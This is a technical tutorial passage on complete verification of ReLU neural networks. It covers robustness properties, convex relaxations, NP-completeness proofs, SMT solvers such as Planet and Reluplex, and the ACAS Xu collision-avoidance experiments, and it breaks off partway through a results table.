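# Complete verification of neural networks with SMT, MILP and branch-and-bound

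## The question a complete verifier answers

Complete verification determines whether a trained neural network meets a stated requirement on every input in a given set. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves the requirement or returns an input that violates it. The field grew out of formal methods, which prove statements about hardware and software, and it also uses tools from optimisation. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers determine whether logical formulas built from statements such as linear inequalities can be satisfied. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) optimises a linear objective when some variables must be whole numbers. Branch-and-bound splits a problem into cases, bounds the output in each, and splits further only where the bound is too loose to settle the case. Researchers have applied these methods to networks that advise aircraft, classify images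 and predict the wear of machine parts.

The usual way to check a network is to run it on many inputs and look at the outputs. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that the input space is effectively infinite, so no set of test inputs covers it, and a network that does well on a large sample can still fail on untested inputs.

### Networks, properties and queries

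A feedforward network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies the values from the layer before by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and passes every resulting number through an activation function. The activation that matters most here is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With a⁽⁰⁾ = x for the input, layer k computes

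z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾a⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾, a⁽ᵏ⁾ = max(z⁽ᵏ⁾, 0),

and the last layer usually omits the ReLU. A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive when its input is negative. It is linear on each side of zero, so the whole network is a function f that consists of linear pieces.

A property states that every input in a set X leads to an output in a set Y:

x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y.

A verifier checks whether the property can be violated, meaning that some x in X has f(x) outside Y. A network paired with one such property is called a query. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) write a query as a triple: the network, the allowed inputs and the unsafe outputs. If an allowed input produces an unsafe output, the verdict is sat (satisfiable) and that input is a counterexample. If no such input exists, the verdict is unsat and the property holds.

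Liu and colleagues take X to be a polytope, which is a region defined by linear inequalities, and Y to be either a polytope or the complement of one. The ReLUs are then the only nonlinear part of the query.

The most common property is local robustness. Let x₀ be an input that a classifier assigns to class c, and let yⱼ be the score of class j. The network is locally robust at x₀ with radius ε if

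‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ y_c > yⱼ for every j ≠ c.

The norm ‖·‖∞ is the largest change in any single coordinate, so for an image the formula allows every pixel to change by up to ε. An allowed input is a counterexample if even one other class scores at least as high as c.

Properties of controllers look different. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, examined 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers: the distance ρ to an intruding aircraft in feet, the direction θ in which the intruder lies, its relative heading ψ, and the two speeds. It returns a score for each of five advisories, and the lowest score wins. One property says that when an intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" must not win:

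A complete verifier determines whether a property holds for every input in a specified region. For an ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network, one such property is that if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then s_COC > sⱼ for some advisory j. Here ρ is the distance to the intruder in feet, θ is the angle to the intruder and ψ is the intruder's relative heading, both in radians, and v_own and v_int are the two aircraft's speeds in feet per second. The network chooses the advisory with the lowest score, so the property means that it never advises "clear of conflict" (COC) in this region.

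Angles are in radians and speeds in feet per second. Katz and colleagues got unsat for all 42 networks to which the property applied. For another property, they found a counterexample that confirmed an inconsistency already seen in simulation, and they planned to retrain that network.

A counterexample does not always mean that the network is faulty. A third property, which failed on 35 networks, required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. The verifier's result was correct, but the property needed revising.

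One algorithm can handle many kinds of property because, as Shmuel and Katz note, any common query can be rewritten to ask whether a network's single output can exceed zero. For robustness, ties aside, that output is the largest of the differences yⱼ − y_c. A few extra ReLUs can compute it, because max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b.

### Sound, complete and "unknown"

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if it reaches a correct verdict on every query of its class, given enough time. Usage varies a little. Liu and colleagues call a tool complete if it never returns "unknown" and every violation it reports is real, and they treat termination as a separate requirement. Katz and colleagues use "sound" to mean that both verdicts are correct. Completeness also depends on the class of queries, since a method can be complete for ReLU networks but incomplete for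 networks with smooth activations.

Three entrants to the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, the field's yearly competition, show how testing, incomplete verification and complete verification differ. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the competition.

SobolBox is close to pure testing. It spreads sample points over the input set, improves the most promising ones by numerical optimisation, and reports unsat when the range of outputs it has found excludes a violation. This unsat can be wrong, because the largest output found is only a lower bound on the true maximum, and a ReLU network can have a spike narrow enough to fit between any finite set of sample points. SobolBox's own description labels these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". Anyone can check its sat verdicts, however, by running the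 network on the counterexample.

SuperSimple also begins with an attack, a gradient-based search for counterexamples. If the attack fails, the tool computes guaranteed bounds on the output. It returns "unsat" if those bounds rule out a violation and "unknown" otherwise, so it is sound but incomplete. The failed attack contributes nothing to the proof, because it gives no mathematical guarantee that the region is safe, as Li, Song and Li (2026) stress in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*.

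α,β-CROWN computes guaranteed limits of the same kind, but where they are too loose it splits the query into cases and computes tighter ones. That extra step is what makes completeness possible.

A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it is given enough time. Katz and colleagues' solver timed out on one ACAS Xu property with a very large input region, and the competition awards zero points for both a timeout and an "unknown" result. Within a fixed time limit, a complete verifier may therefore be no more useful than an incomplete one, but more computing time can still change its outcome.

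### A small network, and two bounds that fail

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to show where the difficulty lies. The inputs x1 and x2 range over [−1, 1], and

z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2, y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2).

The property is y ≤ 2.5. In the query language that Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) define in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, and leaving out the version line, the query reads:

```
(declare-network f
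  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 2.5))
```

The query is satisfiable if some choice of inputs makes all the assertions true at once. The last assertion negates the property. "Real" means the solver can treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, although deployed networks compute with rounded ones.

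Interval bounds are the guaranteed limits that take the least computation. The verifier computes a lowest and a highest possible value, l and u, for every neuron, layer by layer, which is the simplest form of bound propagation. For a weighted sum, the upper limit combines the upper limits of the inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of the inputs with negative weights. Here both z1 and z2 lie in [−2, 2], so each ReLU output lies in [0, 2] and y ≤ 4, which is too loose to prove y ≤ 2.5.

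The bound is loose because it treats the two neurons as independent. An output of 4 would need z1 = z2 = 2 at the same input, but z1 + z2 = 2x1, so x1 would have to be 2.

A better bound keeps the connection to the inputs. The obstacle is that z1 and z2 are unstable neurons: each can be positive or negative over the allowed inputs, so neither ReLU has a fixed linear piece. A relaxation replaces the true behaviour with a larger but simpler set that contains it. The standard one for a ReLU with output a appears in Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, and consists of three inequalities:

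a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

On a plot of a against z, they enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) and *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) both describe this triangle as the convex hull of the ReLU's graph, the smallest convex set that contains it, so no convex relaxation is tighter if l and u are all one knows about z.

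These inequalities and the layer equations turn the bounding problem into a linear program, the problem of finding real values that maximise or minimise a linear expression subject to linear constraints. Polynomial-time algorithms exist, but the simplex method is often faster in practice despite its exponential worst case.

With l = −2 and u = 2, the triangle's upper line is z/2 + 1. Adding the two lines gives

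y ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

This improves on 4 because x2 cancels, but it still exceeds 2.5. At the input (1, 0), both neurons receive z = 1, and the upper line allows each to output up to 1.5, for a total of 3. The real network outputs 2 there. Li and colleagues call such a point a spurious counterexample because it violates the property in the relaxation but satisfies it in the network. A verifier using only the triangle relaxation would return "unknown" even though the property is true.

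### Why relaxation alone is not enough

On a network this small, the relaxation can rule out the violation with a little more work. Ehlers adds the violation to the linear program and recomputes every neuron's limits. If y > 2.5, then x1 + 2 > 2.5, so x1 > 0.5 and neither z1 nor z2 can fall below −0.5. With l = −0.5, the upper line becomes 0.8z + 0.4, which gives y ≤ 1.6x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4, so no violation remains. A relaxation that covers both ReLUs jointly can give a tighter bound. Because y is linear in the two ReLU outputs, the smallest convex set containing all their true combinations gives exactly y ≤ 2.

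The question is whether some relaxation of this sort, perhaps one that takes a lot of computation, would suffice for every network. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman and colleagues (2019) found that even the best relaxation in the layer-by-layer family they studied left a gap in every case they tried, a limit they named the convex relaxation barrier. Loose bounds are still useful, and they note that carefully tuned training with plain interval bounds had produced networks with state-of-the-art verified accuracy.

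*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that the barrier applies to every fixed convex relaxation, even one that handles whole layers jointly. For any margin of error, there is a ReLU network on which the relaxation's bound misses the true value by more than that margin. The barrier had earlier seemed to come from treating each ReLU separately.

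In their opening example, the first part of a network maps a square of inputs onto a shape with two long spikes, whose tips are at (2, 0) and (0, 2). Any convex set containing both tips also contains their midpoint (1, 1), which no input maps to. The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|. Its minimum over the reachable shape is 1, but its value at (1, 1) is 0, and constraints on later layers cannot remove that point from the convex set. Mao and colleagues conclude that relaxations should be used as subroutines in a complete method and cannot replace one.

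The complete method has to split cases. An activation pattern is a choice, for every ReLU, of whether it is active or inactive. An active ReLU obeys a = z and z ≥ 0, while an inactive one obeys a = 0 and z ≤ 0. These constraints are linear and exact. Fixing an activation pattern therefore turns the query into a linear program with no relaxation error at all. The small network has four patterns:

| ReLU 1 | ReLU 2 | Constraints besides the input box | y | Largest y |
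|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2x1 | 2 |
| active | inactive | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| inactive | active | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| inactive | inactive | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every allowed input falls under at least one row, so the true maximum of y is 2 and the query is unsat. Katz and colleagues use the same idea to prove that their method is complete. Splitting on every ReLU makes each case a linear problem, which the simplex method decides in finitely many steps. With n unstable neurons there can be up to 2ⁿ cases, so a practical verifier has to decide most of them without solving each one separately.

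## Why the problem is NP-complete, and what makes an instance hard

Katz and colleagues showed that, for ReLU networks and properties made of linear inequalities, deciding between sat and unsat is NP-complete. This is the standard reason to doubt that any method is fast on every query. A network with n unstable neurons has up to 2ⁿ activation patterns, but that number alone does not prove that verification must be slow, because some method might avoid going through them all.

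NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Polynomial time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give one for all of them, but most computer scientists believe that none exists.

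### A certificate for sat

In verification, "yes" means sat, and the obvious certificate is a counterexample. Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is in NP because one can guess an input, run the network on it and check the inequalities. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out that this argument is incomplete. Inputs are real numbers, and the argument does not rule out a query whose only counterexamples have exponentially many digits, too many to read in polynomial time.

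Sälzer and Lange instead guess an activation pattern, which takes one bit per ReLU. Fixing the pattern leaves a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time. Any solution is a counterexample, and every counterexample is a solution of the linear program for its activation pattern. For example, take the small network from the previous section with the stricter property y ≤ 1.5. The certificate is "both ReLUs active", and the linear program's constraints are x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 and 2x1 > 1.5, with (x1, x2) in the input box. The point (1, 0) is a solution.

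A year later, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) extended the proof to every piecewise-linear activation function and supplied the missing bound. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one of polynomial length, so every sat query has a counterexample of polynomial length. The proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. If that number never exceeds some constant k, a verifier can try all 2ᵏ patterns, and the total time is polynomial in everything else.

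A query is unsat when the property holds on every allowed input. Deciding whether this is the case is coNP-complete, because it is the complement of the NP-complete question of whether a counterexample exists. No known type of certificate is short for every unsat query.

### Turning a logical formula into a network

To prove NP-hardness, Katz and colleagues translated 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem, into verification. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three literals with "or". A literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of truth values makes every clause true. The translation represents true as 1 and false as 0 and builds the network from small parts called gadgets. With Sälzer and Lange's correction to the last one, they are:

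| Gadget | Formula | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| negation | 1 − x | swaps 0 and 1 |
| clause | 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) | 1 if at least one literal is 1, otherwise 0 |
| conjunction | sum of all clause outputs | equals the number of clauses only if every clause is true |
| forcing | ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ | 0 exactly when x is 0 or 1 |

The ReLU in the clause gadget keeps the output at 1 even when two or three literals are true. Sälzer and Lange use the formula

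(X₀ ∨ X₁ ∨ X₂) ∧ (¬X₀ ∨ X₁ ∨ ¬X₂) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃)

as an example. If X₁ and X₂ are true and the other two false, all three clauses output 1 and the sum is 3. If X₀ and X₂ are true and the other two false, the second clause fails and the sum is 2. The query is whether the sum can reach 3 while every forcing gadget outputs 0. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

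The forcing gadget is needed because linear inequalities can confine an input to the interval [0, 1] but not to its two endpoints. Katz and colleagues first used ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), with a small ε, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. They meant only values near 0 and 1 to satisfy this, but Sälzer and Lange showed that every x in [0, 1] does. The error breaks the translation because, with every input at ½, each clause receives 1.5 and outputs 1, so even a contradictory formula yields sat. Katz and colleagues repaired the gadget in a different way in an extended version of their paper, which still had the gap about certificate length. Sälzer and Lange found fault with the proofs but saw no reason to doubt the theorem.

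They also strengthened it. One might hope that verification becomes easy for shallow networks, but a single hidden layer and a single output are enough for NP-hardness. For a formula with v variables and c clauses, they define

y = Σᵢ [ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½)] − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − qⱼ₁ − qⱼ₂ − qⱼ₃),

with every input in [0, 1]. Each variable contributes at most ½, and contributes that much only at 0 or 1. Each false clause subtracts something. So y can reach v/2 only if the formula is satisfiable, and merely bounding one output over a box is already hard. Simple weights do not help either: hardness remains when all weights and biases come from just three values, one negative, one positive and zero. Networks with quantized weights can be harder still.

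Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark, used in the competition VNN-COMP, implements this translation. Ladner and colleagues describe it as 100 random 3-SAT formulas, 50 satisfiable and 50 not, with 2 to 100 variables and between one and five clauses per variable. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons and two outputs. The first output must reach 1, which requires the formula to be true, and the second must not exceed 0, which requires every input to be 0 or 1. With 100 variables and 500 clauses, the hidden layer has 700 neurons. Manino built the benchmark to catch bugs, since the correct verdict on each query is known in advance.

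### Why ordinary queries can be much easier

NP-completeness concerns the hardest queries in a class, and a trained network need not resemble one built to encode a logic problem. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) activation patterns. Yet when Katz and colleagues verified these networks, the number of nested splits always stayed well below 300, and their solver skipped large parts of the search.

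One reason is that many neurons are stable, meaning their limits lie entirely on one side of zero. A stable neuron's linear piece is fixed, so the verifier never has to split on it (*Learning to Split*, 2025). Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023) remove such neurons before verification begins, which leaves a smaller network with the same behaviour on the allowed inputs. More neurons become stable during the search, because each split narrows the set of inputs the verifier is considering. Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) made the verifier NeuralSAT look for newly stable neurons during the search, so that one split can fix the linear pieces of several neurons at once.

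The number of inputs also affects how hard an instance is. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU switches along a line if there are two inputs, along a plane if there are three, and so on. A hundred lines cut the plane into at most 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 regions, so if a hundred ReLUs share two inputs, at most 5,051 of their 2¹⁰⁰ activation patterns can occur. This limit doesn't constrain the 3-SAT translation, which uses a separate input for every variable.

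For local robustness, the radius has a large effect. In the small network, a box of radius up to 0.3 around the point (0.6, 0) keeps both ReLUs active, and one linear program settles any query. A larger box makes both unstable. Katz and colleagues measured the effect on one ACAS Xu network, and three of their five test points gave these results:

| Radius | Point 1 | Point 3 | Point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
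| 0.01 | unsat, 57 s | unsat, 1 s | unsat, 6 s |
| 0.025 | unsat, 609 s | unsat, 53 s | unsat, 221 s |
| 0.05 | sat, 24 s | unsat, 99 s | unsat, 1,331 s |
| 0.075 | sat, 239 s | unsat, 436 s | unsat, 4,344 s |
| 0.1 | sat, 135 s | unsat, 863 s | unsat, 14,560 s |

At point 5, a tenfold increase in radius made the proof take about 2,400 times as long. These timings are from a single solver in 2017, so the trend matters more than the exact times.

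Point 1 behaves differently because its property fails between 0.025 and 0.05. The slowest of its five queries was the last one before that threshold for which the property held. The small network shows why queries near a threshold tend to be hard. Its true maximum is 2, and the triangle relaxation gives an upper limit of 3. This limit immediately proves y ≤ 3.5, and y ≤ 1.5 has an easy counterexample. A property such as y ≤ 2.1 is true, but the first relaxation is too loose to prove it.

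Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, use this to make hard queries. For each rival class, they compute the size of the smallest input change that makes its score equal to the correct class's score. The smallest of these sizes is the exact robustness radius. The robustness property holds at any radius below it, but a radius just below it leaves the verifier almost no slack.

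### Training changes the difficulty

Difficulty depends on how many neurons are unstable, so training a network to have fewer of them can make it easier to verify. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao and colleagues (2019) added a penalty for unstable neurons during training. This made verification a further 4 to 13 times faster on networks whose weights they had already made sparse.

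How a network was trained can affect difficulty more than the radius does. Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen had trained, each to be provably robust at a particular radius. α,β-CROWN attempted 10,000 robustness queries per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. On CIFAR-10, 6.58% of queries timed out for the standard network trained for a radius of 2/255, and 14.33% for a wider version. For the two networks trained for 8/255, a radius four times as large, only 1.34% and 1.32% of queries timed out.

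A plausible explanation is that training for a large radius pushes a network towards behaviour that is easy to bound. It also lowers ordinary accuracy, which for the standard network was 83.54% when trained for the smaller radius and 57.19% when trained for the larger one. The comparison does not contradict the ACAS Xu timings, which came from one fixed network, but it does mean that the radius alone is a poor guide to difficulty when the networks differ.

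### Making a query harder without changing the function

Comparing different networks cannot isolate the effect of unstable neurons, because the networks also compute different functions. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (Li and Nguyen, 2025) presents ReluSplitter, a tool that avoids this problem by rewriting a network so that it has more unstable neurons but computes exactly the same function.

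The trick rests on the identity t = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t). Suppose a neuron receives z = x1 + x2 + 1 and z always lies between 3 and 7, so the neuron is always active. ReluSplitter picks a number inside that range, say 4.5, and replaces the neuron with three:

a = ReLU(z − 4.5), b = ReLU(4.5 − z), output = ReLU(a − b + 4.5).

The output still equals ReLU(z), but a and b are both unstable. In Li and Nguyen's example, the number of unstable neurons rises from two to four.

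The rewriting also makes the network larger, which could slow a verifier by itself, so Li and Nguyen built a control version of each network with the same added structure but no added instability. They started from 350 queries that verifiers could solve quickly and tripled the time limits for the rewritten versions. The table gives the slowdown beyond that of the control, as a multiple of the original solving time. A value of 1 means the instability added as much time as the original run took.

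| Benchmark | Queries | α,β-CROWN, mean / median | NeuralSAT, mean / median |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 156 | 0.06 / 0.02 | 0.72 / 0.09 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 41 | 11.54 / 0.02 | 5.28 / 0.25 |
| Oval21, convolutional | 86 | 1.86 / 0.79 | 8.72 / 1.49 |
| SRI ResNet | 67 | 3.17 / 0.00 | 3.87 / 0.68 |

Instability alone can therefore make a query much harder. In the worst case, an SRI ResNet query took α,β-CROWN more than 180 times as long. Li and Nguyen also reran 55 rewritten queries that had timed out, and only seven finished within 20 minutes. But the medians are far below the means, so a minority of queries account for most of the slowdown. Li and Nguyen attribute this gap to trivial queries, which spend most of their running time loading software and files. Time limits also hide part of the slowdown on the hardest queries.

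### Where the count of unstable neurons fails

On ACAS Xu, the added instability had almost no effect on α,β-CROWN, probably because these networks have only five inputs, so a verifier can split the input ranges instead of the neurons. The same rewriting slowed the verifier Marabou by an average of 1.59 times the original solving time, again beyond the control. The number of unstable neurons therefore predicts difficulty only when the search method is also taken into account.

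Rewriting can also change solving times without adding instability. Marabou solved the MNIST control versions faster than the originals, even though the control versions were larger. α,β-CROWN timed out on some control versions of SRI ResNet but quickly solved the original and destabilised versions.

More fundamentally, the count treats neurons as independent. Four independent unstable neurons would have 2⁴ = 16 activation patterns, but in ReluSplitter's gadget a and b can never both be active, because their inputs have opposite signs. A verifier that uses this fact needs only one split to determine the states of both.

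Troxell and colleagues build networks around such hidden links. In one construction, two neurons receive w·x + b₁ and −w·x + b₂, where b₁ + b₂ is positive. Either neuron can be inactive, but not both, because their inputs add up to b₁ + b₂. The network takes the larger output from each pair, and the smallest of these is the correct class's score. This score is always positive and every other class scores 0, so the property holds. The proof is short, but interval bounds fail to prove the property because they allow both neurons in a pair to output 0.

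A large network can also be easy to verify. Another of their constructions starts with a layer that computes t + ReLU(α − x) + ReLU(x − β) for each input coordinate. This equals the constant t whenever x lies between α and β. If the allowed inputs stay in that range, every later layer is constant too, however large the rest of the network is. In exact arithmetic, interval bounds settle the query without splitting, and the only remaining work is to propagate the bounds through the layers.

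For this reason, Troxell and colleagues describe each query by a "Difficulty Profile", a set of measurable quantities that capture separate sources of hardness. They ran five leading verifiers on their constructions and found that different kinds of query exposed different weaknesses.

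## SMT solving: from NeVer to Reluplex and Marabou

Some of the earliest complete verifiers for neural networks were based on SMT solvers. A ReLU network suits these solvers because it consists of linear equations plus one either-or choice per ReLU.

### How an SMT solver divides the work

Modern SMT solvers such as Z3 use an architecture called DPLL(T). The underlying search procedure for true-or-false formulas, DPLL, is named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. The T stands for the theory, which here is linear arithmetic over real numbers.

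An SMT solver combines a SAT (satisfiability) solver with a theory solver. The SAT solver represents every choice as a true-or-false variable. It guesses values, works out which other values must follow, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. The theory solver checks whether the linear constraints that correspond to those guesses have a common solution. If they have none, the SAT solver records the conflict as a new clause, so it never makes the same combination of guesses again.

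The small network from the first section, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) with inputs in [−1, 1], shows the division. Suppose the query is whether y ≥ 2.5 is possible, and the SAT solver first guesses that both ReLUs are inactive. Then y = 0, which is a conflict. Setting ReLU 1 inactive is enough to cause a conflict, because y then equals the output of ReLU 2, which never exceeds 2. The solver can therefore record that ReLU 1 is active, which excludes two of the four activation patterns. Recording only that at least one ReLU is active would exclude just one. The same reasoning shows that ReLU 2 is active, and with both active y = 2x1 ≤ 2, so the query is unsat after three checks.

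The saving is tiny in this example but grows with the network. With n ReLUs, a clause that mentions k of them excludes 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ activation patterns, so shorter clauses exclude more.

### NeVer and Planet

Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella applied SMT solvers to neural networks in 2010 with a tool called NeVer. Their networks used the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped activation function that linear arithmetic cannot express. NeVer replaced each sigmoid with a piecewise-linear abstraction and passed the result to an off-the-shelf SMT solver. If the solver found a spurious counterexample, NeVer refined the abstraction and ran the solver again.

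This worked only for very small networks. Ehlers gives their size as 6 nodes, and Katz and colleagues put the method's limit at 20 hidden nodes. In a 2015 study cited by Ehlers, Scheibler and colleagues found a 26-node pendulum controller challenging even for an extended version of a state-of-the-art solver.

Planet, which Ehlers built in 2017, verifies piecewise-linear networks with a specialised solver instead of a general SMT solver. The SAT solver MiniSat chooses linear pieces for the neurons. Before each new choice, the linear-programming library GLPK checks whether the choices so far are feasible. Planet uses the triangle relaxation for every undecided ReLU, so it can often reject an activation pattern long before the pattern is complete.

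To keep the learned clauses short, Planet uses elastic filtering. It loosens the constraint behind each guess with a slack variable, which measures how far the solution breaks that constraint, and minimises the total slack. Planet then makes the constraint with the largest slack strict again and repeats until the linear program has no solution. The guesses made strict by then are enough to cause the conflict, so only they go into the clause. Planet also propagates bounds after every guess, because fixing one neuron often determines others. This takes time linear in the size of the network, far less than solving a linear program.

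Ehlers tested Planet on 500 queries about a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. The SMT solver Yices and the commercial optimiser Gurobi were too slow for practical use on the plain encoding. When Ehlers added Planet's linear relaxation to their input, Yices became faster but was still slower than Planet, while Gurobi became slightly faster than Planet on most queries. Much of Planet's advantage therefore came from the relaxation.

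A second test used a digit classifier with 1,341 nodes, much larger than the networks NeVer handled. Planet proved in under two minutes that changing the brightness of the inner pixels by up to 8% could not turn one particular 3 into a 4. With a limit of 12%, it timed out after four hours. Ehlers also used Planet to search for images that the network scores as a 2 by a wide margin over every other digit. Planet found one with a margin of 30 in about 33 minutes and proved in under five minutes that none exists with a margin of 50, but it timed out at 35. As with the robustness queries in the previous section, the hardest query fell between an easier satisfiable one and an easier unsatisfiable one.

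### Reluplex: simplex with broken ReLUs

Katz and colleagues also published their solver, Reluplex, in 2017. The name combines "ReLU" with "simplex", the standard algorithm for linear programs. Planet chooses linear pieces and then checks them, whereas Reluplex temporarily allows ReLUs to have outputs that don't match their inputs and repairs them one at a time. It tries a specific linear piece for a ReLU only when repairs keep failing.

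Simplex stores the linear equations in a tableau, which expresses some variables, called basic, in terms of the others, called non-basic. It also keeps a current value and lower and upper bounds for every variable. The values always satisfy the equations but may violate the bounds. An update changes a non-basic variable and recomputes the basic ones. The solver cannot change a basic variable directly, so if one is out of bounds, it pivots, rewriting the equations to swap that variable with a non-basic one that has room to move in the required direction. If no such non-basic variable exists, the constraints have no solution.

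Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, a backward-facing variable b for its input and a forward-facing variable f for its output. The tableau contains no equation between them, so the solver checks separately whether f = max(b, 0). If not, it changes b or f to make the equation hold, pivoting first if necessary.

For the small network, take the false property y ≤ 1.5 and search for a counterexample with y ≥ 1.6. Leaving out some bookkeeping variables, the starting tableau is

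b1 = x1 + x2, b2 = x1 − x2, y = f1 + f2,

with every value at zero. The search can then run as follows:

| Step | x1 | x2 | b1 | f1 | b2 | f2 | y | Remaining fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 1.6 |
| 1. Pivot y with f1, set y to 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | ReLU 1 |
| 2. Pivot b1 with x1, set b1 to 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | x1 is above 1; ReLU 2 |
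| 3. Pivot x1 with x2, set x1 to 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.6 | ReLU 2 |
| 4. Pivot b2 with x1, set b2 to 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | none |

In step 1, for example, the pivot turns y = f1 + f2 into f1 = y − f2, so raising y to 1.6 also raises f1. ReLU 1 now has an output of 1.6 for an input of 0. Step 2 repairs this mismatch but pushes x1 out of bounds, which the solver corrects before handling ReLU 2. The final point (0.8, 0.8) is a real counterexample, and the solver found it without splitting on either ReLU.

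Repairs can also repeat in a cycle. Suppose the search reaches x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, with b1 = f1 = 0, b2 = 2, f2 = 1.6 and y = 1.6. Only ReLU 2 is violated. Raising f2 to 2 forces f1 down to −0.4, because the two must add up to y. If the solver then lowers f2 to bring f1 back to zero, it returns to the original assignment. Raising y to 2 would have solved the query, but the rules don't require it.

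Reluplex counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits on it when the count reaches five, a threshold that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. The procedure terminates because it repairs each ReLU only a limited number of times before splitting and because simplex terminates under suitable pivoting rules.

### Bounds that remove ReLUs

Reluplex also tightens bounds by applying the interval arithmetic from the first section to the equations in the tableau. Pivots and splits change these equations, so repeating this step during the search can give tighter bounds.

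For the true property y ≤ 2.5, the starting equation y = f1 + f2 gives only the bound y ≤ 4. After the solver splits on both ReLUs, the rule gives y ≤ 2 in every branch, so the bounds alone prove the property.

Tighter bounds also make more ReLUs stable. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs fixed all the others. A contradiction between bounds may show that the latest splits were irrelevant. If the eighth nested split exposes a conflict that the fifth one caused, the solver undoes splits eight, seven and six together.

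Reluplex has a weaker relaxation than Planet, according to *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019). The same paper notes that Planet has no heuristic for choosing which neuron to split on first. Reluplex has a crude one, which is to split on ReLUs whose constraints are repeatedly violated, since those are probably the ones that matter.

### The ACAS Xu experiment

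Katz and colleagues used ACAS Xu as a realistic test. Its developers had stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, large enough to be a concern on certified aircraft hardware, and were exploring neural networks as a replacement. The 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, together take up less than 3 MB. Each has 300 ReLUs across six hidden layers. Earlier certification work had relied partly on 1.5 million simulated encounters.

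Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. The times below are totals for all the networks in a row:

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the "clear of conflict" score is at most 1500 | 41 | unsat | 110 h |
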